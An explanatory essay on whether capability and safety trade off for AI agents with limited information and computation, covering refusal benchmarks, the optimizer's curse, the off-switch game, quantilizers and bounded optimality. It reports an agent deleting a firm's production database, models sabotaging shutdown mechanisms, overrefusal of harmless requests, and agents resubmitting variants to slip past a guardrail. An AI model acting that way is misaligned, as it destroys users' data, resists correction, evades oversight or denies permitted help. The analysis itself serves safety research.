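# Whether capability and safety trade off in AI systems with limited information and computation

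## What do capability, safety and a trade-off mean for an agent with limits?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat is an agent, and so is a program built on a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) that reads a company's files, runs commands and sends messages for an employee. People who use such a program want it to be capable, meaning that it gets the work done, and safe, meaning that it does no damage along the way. Researchers have argued for years over whether a developer must give up some of one to get more of the other. They call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. Some think the tax can be negative, meaning that a single change can make a system both safer and better at its job.

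Every real agent makes decisions with incomplete information and limited time to think. Part of the argument about the tax is about what happens when developers train a system to account for these limits.

### The ideal agent and the real one

Decision theory begins with an agent that has no shortage of time to think. For each action open to it, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies the two and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

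EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a company asks a software agent to clean up its shared drive, and the agent finds a folder named "old_backup". The agent believes there is a 95% chance that the folder is junk, in which case deleting it is worth 20 units. Otherwise, the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, and deleting it loses 2,000 units. The expected utility of deletion is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −81. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, so the agent does that without finding out what is inside. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the agent takes the expectation over its own beliefs. An ideal agent can therefore make the best choice given what it knows and still destroy something valuable.

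The decision depended on what the agent knew. If the agent had put the chance of losing the accounts at 0.1%, the same sum would have come to about +18, and it would have deleted the folder. A system's informational limits are what it does not know about the world, about what people want, or about the effects of its actions. The clean-up job involves all three. The agent may not know which files are in use, whether "clean up" covers old drafts that somebody is fond of, or what a command will do. OpenAI warns in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide commands that permanently wipe data.

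Something close to this happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's whole production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to its cloud provider. Reports differ slightly on what the agent was supposed to be doing. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's written account, in which it said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only a test copy of the system and had not read the provider's documentation on the point. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, since the model composes it afterwards. If the account is right, the documentation contained the fact the agent lacked, and the agent might have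 found it with a little more work.

Computational limits are limits on the time, memory and processing a system can use to reach a decision, and they would remain even if the agent had every fact. For example, an agent might have a complete list of the files and of every program that opens them. If two folders contain copies of the same contracts, deleting either one is harmless but deleting both would be disastrous, so the agent cannot safely judge the folders one at a time. With 40 folders to keep or delete, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and checking a million per second would take nearly thirteen days. With 300 folders, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. A sensible program would skip most of the search by looking for duplicates first, but shortcuts like this sometimes miss things.

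Chess is the clearest case of limited computation, because both players can see the whole board. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would certainly find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. People face the same limit. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, recall the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which is met by the best program that a given machine can run.

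*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes today's agents as using limited resources to pursue goals that people often under-specify, through actions that may be impossible to undo.

### What the scores measure

Capability is how well a system does the tasks people give it. Safety is how rarely and how mildly it causes harm or acts outside what people authorised it to do. Each is scored separately, by a stated measure. For the clean-up agent, a tester might build a hundred mock drives and count those on which the agent frees the space the company asked for (capability) and those on which it destroys nothing anyone needed and stays within its permissions (safety). A more careful safety score would penalise losing a payroll database more than losing a lunch menu. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how language-model agents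 fail, concludes that improvements in capability and in safety appear to be only partially correlated.

Refusals show how much the choice of measure matters. An agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was one of the early tests for the opposite failing, refusing harmless requests. It contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 questions that a model should usually refuse. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions, including one about where to buy a can of coke. A Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and turned down all but one of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute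 the needless refusals to models reacting to single words. If that is right, many of those refusals were mistakes that did not make the models any safer.

Combining the two halves of such a test into one number loses most of this information. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals declined 9.2% of the safe XSTest questions and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, so it made the right decision on 379 of 450 questions, or 84%. A model that complied with everything would score 56%, and one that refused everything would score 44%. The model that always complies scores higher only because the test has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. Newer tests for agents separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), the grader decides whether a refusal was justified, for instance by a policy or a missing approval, or whether the agent turned down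 a legitimate and safe action.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) illustrates the distinction with 144 simulated jobs, including a request to delete files from a nearly full disk. A grading model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness, which here means capability. These are the typical scores Plaut gives for several kinds of behaviour, with the disk clean-up job added as an example.

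| Behaviour | In the clean-up job | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total refusal | Declines to touch the drive | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | Deletes the largest folders unread | 0–1 | 3 |
| Spots what is unclear and offers options without acting | Lists candidates and asks which to delete | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts | Checks what is in use, then deletes the rest | 3 | 3 |

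The original instructions for scoring helpfulness told the grader, in effect, to judge whether the agent had completed the task *safely*, so an agent that deleted folders without reading them lost marks for both helpfulness and safety. This made capability and safety correlate partly by definition. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness instructions, and reckless deletion now earns full marks for helpfulness. The original wording is not wrong either, since a company that lost its accounts would not consider the job done well. But readers need to know which version produced the scores to judge whether capability and safety conflict.

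A bad measure can also create a conflict between capability and safety. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, examine the usual score for agents, which gives one point for refusing a malicious request and one for complying with a benign one. Two agents that agree to tidy a folder get the same point, even if one uses a tool confined to that folder and the other a tool with power over the whole account, because the score leaves out what an action had authority to touch. It also treats a refusal as both resisting an attack and failing to do the job, so a model can look more resistant only by looking less competent. Li and Zhao would score competence, restraint (staying within the authority granted) and resistance to hijacking separately. They also call the alignment tax "an artifact, not a price". Their formula supports their criticism of this score, but the general conclusion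 seems too strong, because Plaut scored capability and safety separately and the models he trained still lost one as they gained the other.

### The Pareto frontier

Four invented designs for the clean-up agent have these scores out of 100 for capability and safety, in that order: A (60, 60), B (80, 50), C (70, 80) and D (85, 65).

Economists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. C dominates A, since it is ahead by 10 points on capability and 20 on safety. D dominates both A and B. C and D make up the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other available design dominates. A company that moves from A to C gives up nothing on either measure, but choosing between C and D involves a trade-off, because D scores 15 points higher on capability and 15 points lower on safety.

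Suppose an engineer has seen only A and B. Because B is more capable and less safe than A, the engineer might conclude that more capable agents are generally less safe. That would be a mistake, because D beats both designs on both scores. The frontier also depends on which designs are available. If someone invents a design E that scores (88, 82), C and D will no longer be on the frontier.

An agent can also be on the frontier without being useful. One that refuses everything, at (0, 100), is on it because no agent can be safer. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which describes a way of correcting agents' mistakes, addresses this by setting minimum scores and discarding corrections that consist only of refusing before it identifies the frontier.

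As a real example, Plaut gives scores for 28 versions of language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, before he trained any of them. Only four are on the frontier according to one of his two graders: GPT-5 (2.49 for helpfulness, 2.62 for safety), GPT-5.1 (2.60, 2.51), Qwen 3 14B in its reasoning mode (2.73, 1.80) and a compressed version of Qwen 3 32B in the same mode (2.81, 1.73). Each of the other 24 scored lower on both helpfulness and safety than some other model on the list. The smallest gaps may well be noise, but most of these models clearly had room to improve on both scores at once.

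### Three different claims about a trade-off

People who say that safety and capability trade off may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Claims of a trade-off most often mean that making a given model safer reduces its ability. This loss is the alignment tax in its ordinary sense, and it can be tested by scoring one model before and after safety training. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) calls the trade-off between safety and helpfulness well documented, citing studies in which safety training made models less helpful or led them to reject harmless requests. Plaut's experiment is a clear case for agents. Across every training recipe he tried on four fairly small models, helpfulness tended to fall as safety rose, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once only produced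 another point near that line. However, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that training computer-operating agents on ordinary and hazardous tasks together made them substantially safer and preserved their ability.

A much stronger claim is that even the best possible designs must trade one quality for the other. Establishing it takes a proof or a general argument that covers every possible design, which no before-and-after test can do. Plaut's line shows where his methods took his four models. He notes that GPT-5.1, which he did not train, is both safe and helpful on the same tasks, and he leaves open whether the line reflects his training method, too little data or something fundamental. In the invented example, retraining B into A would raise safety by 10 points and lower capability by 20, a heavy tax, but it would not show what lies between C and D. Some slope at the far end of the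 frontier is almost guaranteed, because an agent that always refuses can hardly fail a test that counts only harm. The practical question is how steep the slope is among designs that anyone would want to use.

The third meaning is that deploying more capable systems may increase the total risk in the world, even if each model is safer. Suppose a clean-up agent destroys something important in one job out of 1,000, and companies give it 10,000 jobs a year, so it causes 10 disasters a year. A better agent does so in one job out of 5,000, but because it is better, companies give it 200,000 jobs a year, and it causes 40 disasters. They will probably also give it wider permissions, which would make each disaster worse.

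Two recent statements that seem to conflict can therefore both be true, because the first is about the rate of harmful actions and the second is about exposure. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions in realistic tests, such as unauthorised transactions or data loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that risks generally increase with autonomy, and recommends matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use. The rate needs some caution because it is OpenAI's own figure, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

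### Allowing for the limits

An agent cannot get rid of its limits, but it can take account of them, and four terms describe how.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. If the clean-up agent is 99.9% sure that each of a thousand folders is junk, and fifty of them turn out to matter, it is badly calibrated, and its expected-utility calculation will repeatedly lead it to delete things it should keep.

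Abstention means declining to answer or act when the agent's confidence is too low. For example, the agent leaves the folder "old_backup" where it is and moves on to the next one.

Deference means leaving decisions to a human, including whether to switch the system off. Here the agent would ask the finance department about the folder and stop work if someone told it to.

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking. Psychologists coined the term for people, but here it describes a function in an AI system. An example is registering that a confident guess about a folder's contents is based only on the folder's name, and that opening the folder would show whether the guess is right.

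The disputed thesis is that training a system to do these things makes it both more capable and safer. Its defenders observe that failed jobs and harmful ones often have the same causes, such as a confident guess, a misread instruction or an unforeseen consequence. An agent that opens the folder before deciding will clear away more real junk and lose fewer accounts. On this view, today's systems are like design A, well inside the frontier, and attending to their limits is one of the easier ways to reach C.

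Those who deny the thesis answer that each of these habits has a drawback. Looking things up takes time, abstention leaves work undone, and deference takes up the attention of the people the agent was supposed to relieve. They can grant that a little care makes a careless agent both safer and more capable, and still hold that these gains soon run out and that any further safety must reduce capability. They can add that an agent with a better grasp of its own abilities is better equipped for harmful work as well as useful work. The strongest form of the denial is in *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which claims to prove that the process of optimising for capability is itself "actively hostile to safety".

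## How can allowing for missing information make an agent both more effective and safer?

When an agent chooses among several plans by estimating what each would achieve, the plan with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An agent that corrects for it can both do its job better and cause less harm.

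### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler start with three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each one, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, but the option's true value is still zero. The selection causes the disappointment, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked.

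The more options an agent compares, the more luck inflates the highest estimate. The highest of 30 such estimates is too high by about 2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 1,000 by about 3.2. An agent that searches through more plans without estimating them more accurately therefore becomes more overconfident about the one it picks.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, though the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces their original figures because of an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (originally printed as 0.22), and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.21, and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the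 time.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already believes about options of that kind, which statisticians call its prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers relied on this Bayesian approach. If options of this kind are worth zero on average, their true values have variance V (the square of the standard deviation), and the error in an estimate has variance E, then:

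corrected estimate = estimate × V / (V + E)

Suppose the clean-up agent has two plans for freeing space on the company's drive, and the true values of such plans have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Plan A is an untested script that the agent has just written. Its estimated value is 3, with an error variance of 9. Plan B is a standard tool for removing duplicates, with an estimated value of 1 and an error variance of 0.25. The corrected estimate is 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 for A and 1 × 1/1.25 = 0.8 for B.

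An agent that takes the estimates at face value runs the script, expecting a value of 3 but getting 0.3 on average. An agent that allows for errors in the estimates uses the standard tool and gets 0.8 on average, as it expected. The second agent is also much safer. If a value below −1 means that the company has lost something it needed, the chance of that loss is 8.5% with the script and about 1 in 35,000 with the standard tool.

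The correction improved the choice here only because one estimate was much less reliable than the other. In the example with three worthless options, all the estimates are equally unreliable, so shrinking them doesn't change their order. The analyst makes the same choice and is only less surprised by the result. Correction can still help in such a case if one alternative has a known value, such as leaving the drive alone. If plan A also took up 1 unit of staff time, it would look worth 2 but really be worth −0.7, so the agent would do better to leave the drive alone.

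The corrected agent also still maximises value, so safety is only a by-product. If it is offered a plan C with an estimate of 9 and an error variance of 9, the corrected estimate is 0.9. The agent will prefer C to B because C's corrected estimate is 0.1 higher, even though the chance of a serious loss rises from 1 in 35,000 to 2.3%. The choice between B and C is a real trade-off between value and safety, unlike the choice of A, which was a mistake.

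### The off-switch game

Besides discounting its estimates, an agent can ask someone who knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has a reason to let a human overrule it. An old worry is that a machine with a fixed goal will resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. The paper instead models a robot that aims to produce whatever a particular human values but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

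Suppose that deleting a folder is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a human who never makes a mistake, only the good deletions go ahead. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, three times as much as acting at once, and the company never loses a folder it needed.

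Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If U is the value of the action to the human, the advantage of deferring to a faultless human over the agent's next best choice is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4, and deferring does beat acting by 4. The advantage is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly, but it can be tiny. Neth (2025) goes through Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

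The agent benefits because the human's decision is evidence about whether the deletion is a good idea. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would provide no such evidence, so the agent would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e. With a 10% error rate, that is 5, still far better than acting alone, and deferring stops being worthwhile only when the error rate reaches 40%. Errors may also come from miscommunication, as in Neth's example of an assistant that sometimes mishears "yes" as "no".

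If the agent is instead 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to a human with error rate e is worth 9.9 − 10e, so an error rate of 1% removes the reason to defer. When the stakes are equal, as here, the agent gains from deferring only if the human is wrong less often than the agent would be. The gain must also outweigh the value lost by interrupting someone. An agent that is 60% sure should accept a loss of up to 4 units of value to ask a faultless human, while an agent that is 99% sure should accept a loss of only up to 0.1.

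If the agent is 99% sure and the human errs 2% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.7. An agent that maximises value will therefore act alone, and 1% of its deletions will be harmful. If it asked first, harmful deletions would occur in only 0.02% of cases, because both the agent and the human would have to be wrong. Asking would therefore prevent 98% of the harm and lose about 1% of the value. Many companies would accept that trade-off, but the agent in this model will ask only if the designer gives harm more weight.

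Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a kinder model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes as more is at stake. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first part of the formula grows with the agent's uncertainty and the human's good judgment. The second is what the agent would lose if those overrulings were random. The second part is larger in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler should not have an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

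In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents produced the most value on average when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty made them more willing to defer but less useful, and this loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. The researchers also conclude that overconfident agents are hard to correct.

Correcting overconfidence, however, can improve both scores. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that each deletion is good when only 60% are, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts. It actually gets 2 on average, and 40% of its deletions are harmful. If it had been accurate about its reliability, it would have deferred, averaged 5.5 and done harm in 2% of cases. This is the theoretical argument for training language models to state their confidence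 accurately.

### What happens when the agent has learned enough?

An agent that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. The clean-up agent might begin 60% sure about a typical folder and be 99% sure after a thousand jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as their answer to Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

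Even before it has finished learning what people want, an agent may do better by blocking the off switch, watching people to find out what they want, and then acting. Suppose the agent is 60% sure, as before, but could block the switch, investigate, and reach the right answer 99% of the time. That would be worth 5.9, compared with 5.5 for deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time, so the agent would block the switch while still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, because the human's decision is its only source of information about what the human wants.

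Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that really has learned what people want should sometimes overrule them, as a good parent sometimes overrules a furious toddler. They add that a well-designed agent would keep learning for a long time before doing anything drastic, because when a great deal is at stake, even a little more information is worth a long wait. In their view, the danger is an agent that has become confident of the wrong thing. That happens if its prior gave no weight to what people actually want, or if it misreads how people's actions relate to what they want.

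The critics agree that this is the danger and see it as the reason for having an off switch. Nobody knows how to write a prior that is certain to lead to the right answer, so the designers may get it wrong. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because the agent judges what counts as a mistake by the beliefs its designers gave it. If it is certain that the company wants an empty drive, it may treat a shout of "stop" as a sign that the employee is confused.

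The most defensible position seems to be a more modest one, that current systems are far from knowing everything people want, and that uncertainty can keep them correctable while researchers look for something better. On this view, allowing for missing information still makes agents with a lot to learn both more effective and safer, but it gives no assurance about very capable agents with mistaken beliefs.

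The off-switch game is also hard to apply to current language models. Nobody programs them with a list of possible human preferences and a probability for each, and Neth remarks that nothing in today's architectures obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, the 2025 models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take precedence. The off-switch game is better read as a goal for designers than as a prediction about these models.

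### Fallible humans and uncertain machines

The original game gave the agent its beliefs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent learns them from a human's choices, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the result. The human compares pairs of options and tells the agent which one she prefers in each. The agent uses these comparisons to estimate how much she values each option, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. She is boundedly rational, meaning that her mental limits lead her to make mistakes. When two options are close in value to her, she has trouble telling them apart and may pick the worse one.

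They prove that if the human never makes mistakes, the robot always does at least as well by deferring. If she does make mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty about what she values, deferring is never the best choice. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot of this kind to stay under the supervision of a fallible person, but it is not sufficient, as the earlier example of the agent that was 99% sure shows. Asking must also have little downside. If it has any, a robot without uncertainty will not defer even to a perfect human, because it is already certain of the answer.

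Benavoli and colleagues then studied the effect of limited computation. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot received 30 error-prone comparisons and worked out its beliefs by one of four methods. The method that needs the least computation uses only the single best-fitting estimate of the human's values, which they liken to using an ordinary neural network. With that method, the robot never deferred. The other three methods account for uncertainty, with varying accuracy and amounts of computation, and they led to similar decisions. In these simulations, even a rough allowance for uncertainty provided most of the benefit.

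Neth is more pessimistic about approximation. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case, and a sensible agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. However small that doubt is, there is some situation in which the agent does best to refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information, because it could mislead them. Neth's argument is compatible with the simulations, which are about typical cases. A designer can expect a rough treatment of uncertainty to help most of the time, but cannot promise that it always will.

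The other two terms in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper address cases where the basic model fails. One is incomplete preferences. An employee may be unable to say whether she would rather keep some old drafts or have more space, because she cares about both and they are hard to compare. If the agent forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The agent will interpret this as a high error rate and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

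The second concerns shutdown commands. With ordinary utilities, enough small gains outweigh any loss, so some amount of freed space would always justify ignoring an order to stop. Non-Archimedean utilities rule this out by making some things infinitely more important than others. Benavoli and colleagues use a version in which the agent ranks its options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends this to five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little unintended impact, and finally doing the task.

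One objection is that an agent is never completely certain, so two actions will almost always differ slightly in their chance of satisfying the top priority. The agent would then spend all its effort on that priority and never get to the task. Nayebi responds by turning the safety goals into simple checks on the next action, such as whether the agent has waited for approval, that several actions can pass equally well.

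A strict ranking would keep the 99%-sure agent under supervision, which uncertainty alone did not do. But when the human errs 2% of the time, the company would lose 0.1 units per folder, so at this point making the agent safer makes it less effective.

### Where the joint gain ends

Correcting estimates depends on a reasonable prior. In the example with the untested script and the standard tool, the tool is the better choice as long as the variance of true values is below about 4.1, so assuming a variance of 1 leaves a fair margin for error. If the real variance is 9, the script is worth 1.5 on average and the tool 0.97, so an agent that still chooses the tool is too cautious and loses about half a unit. A prior that is too optimistic is more dangerous. Suppose the drive is unusually fragile and such plans are worth −2 on average. Given the same estimate, the script is now worth −1.5. If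 it is the only plan available, an agent that still assumes an average of 0 will expect a gain of 0.3 and run it.

The benefits of asking a human also depend on which mistakes the human makes. Suppose the agent that is 60% sure asks a reviewer who gets 10% of all decisions wrong. If the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad deletions, 4% of the agent's proposals end in harm. That falls to zero if every mistake is a refusal of a good deletion, and rises to 10% if every mistake is an approval of a bad one. The expected value is 5 in all three cases, because the calculation treats a missed gain and an equal loss as the same. The most harmful pattern is quite plausible, because a busy reviewer who sees only a folder's name will tend to approve deleting whatever looks like junk, including the folders that the agent has already mistaken for junk. Asking a second person who makes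 the same mistakes adds very little.

Some harms are missing from the objective. Suppose the agent correctly estimates what each deletion is worth to the company, but the drive also holds files that a supplier relies on. Better estimates will not protect the supplier, because the calculation does not include the supplier's loss. Deferring to an employee who does not know or care about those files will not help either. An agent that is better at finding things to delete will do more of this damage, so in this case greater capability makes the agent less safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that greater computing power can amplify a small ambiguity in people's instructions.

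### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit such harms without having to list them. Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the ways careful employees have cleaned up drives in the past, with each action appearing as often as it does in practice. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to work, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random instead of choosing the best action it can find.

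Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its ordinary level, even if the harmful actions are the ones that look best to the agent. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

Suppose employees destroy something important in one in 1,000 clean-ups, and the agent's estimates of how well their methods work follow a bell curve. The trade-off then looks like this.

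| Fraction q | Average estimated performance, in standard deviations above an ordinary clean-up | Highest possible rate of serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies ordinary behaviour) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% (no protection) |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds about 0.9 standard deviations of performance and makes the worst case ten times worse. The real gain is probably smaller, since the performance figures are the agent's own estimates and subject to the optimizer's curse. The real harm may also be smaller, because if damaging methods are no more likely than others to rank highly, the agent picks one 0.1% of the time whatever q is.

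The guarantee depends on how good the collection of ordinary actions is. If employees are careless, the agent will be careless too. It will also never find a brilliant method that no employee would have tried. The protection weakens when a task has many steps, because steps that are each harmless can cause harm in combination. If the agent makes ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was in ordinary work. An agent could instead rank whole ten-step plans, but it would need examples of complete plans to start from.

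### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues go further and propose a system, Scientist AI, that does not act at all. It has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain observed data, and the second uses those theories to answer questions. Both explicitly track uncertainty, which Bengio and colleagues expect to reduce the risk of overconfident predictions.

Suppose nobody has opened the folder "old_backup" for a year. Based on the evidence, there is a 70% chance that the folder is junk and a 30% chance that it holds accounts the company needs only for audits. A system that keeps only the likelier explanation will report that deletion is safe, while one that keeps both will report a 30% chance of serious loss.

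One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. It estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk is higher than people have decided to tolerate. With a limit of 1%, the agent could not delete the folder until someone had found out more. Because the check is outside the agent, the agent does not have to see any advantage in asking, unlike the robot in the off-switch game.

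The optimizer's curse also affects the guardrail. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans, and an agent responds to each rejection by submitting a slightly different version. If the guardrail's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 harmful versions will pass. The harmful versions that pass are the ones whose danger the guardrail has underestimated. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but the agent would also have to abandon some good plans that the guardrail had wrongly rejected.

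Bengio and colleagues also argue that understanding the world is intrinsically safer than acting on it. That depends on the system remaining a pure predictor, and they propose measures to keep it one, such as a training objective that does not depend on interacting with the real world. Their paper is a research plan without equations, so it does not show whether those measures would work or how capable the finished system would be.

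How much usefulness a system loses by not acting depends on the job. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, where people mostly need a good explanation or a well-designed experiment, and they argue that it could design experiments without being an agent. But tidying a company's drive requires deleting files. A Scientist AI could report a 30% chance that the folder contains the accounts, and an employee or another program would still have to open it, decide whether to delete it, and do the work.

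## How does allowing for the cost of thinking affect performance and safety?

An agent that opens every folder, asks about every deletion and estimates every possible harm will make few mistakes, but it may never finish the job. A practical agent therefore has to decide how much to think about each choice. Getting this right improves its performance almost by definition, but the effect on safety depends on whose losses the agent counts when it decides to stop thinking.

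### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four senses in which an agent can be rational. A perfectly rational agent is the ideal agent of decision theory, which calculates instantly. A calculatively rational agent eventually works out the action that would have been best when it started calculating, like a chess program that finds the right move far too late. A metalevel rational agent also chooses what to calculate, and stops when further calculation is not worth the time. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best overall on its machine.

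Metalevel rationality leads to a regress. To decide whether to open a folder, an agent must estimate the value of opening it. That estimate also takes time, so the agent must first decide whether it is worth making, and so on. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best calculation is often harder than solving the original problem.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs instead of individual decisions. If l is a program, M is the machine and E is the set of environments the agent might face, then:

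best program = the l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

V is the expected utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program, including the effects of its delays. The designer compares programs in advance, when there is more time. The program with the highest V might contain a crude rule, such as opening any folder larger than a gigabyte before deleting it, and it doesn't have to work out whether that rule is justified while it runs. Moral philosophers similarly turned from judging single acts to judging general rules, though Russell and Subramanian note that the philosophers had other reasons for doing so.

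A best program always exists under this definition, but it can be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot name the best one for chess. They do find the best programs for a much simpler kind of machine, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter. The sorter reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it has neither routed nor rejected a letter when the next one arrives, it jams.

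One of their numerical examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, and the machine uses the best answer it has at the deadline. Their formula gives these results for four possible programs.

| Program | Expected value | Chance of having no answer at the deadline |
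|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.16 | 20% |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 | 50% |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 | 70% |
| 2-second procedure, then 5-second procedure | 0.25 | 20% |

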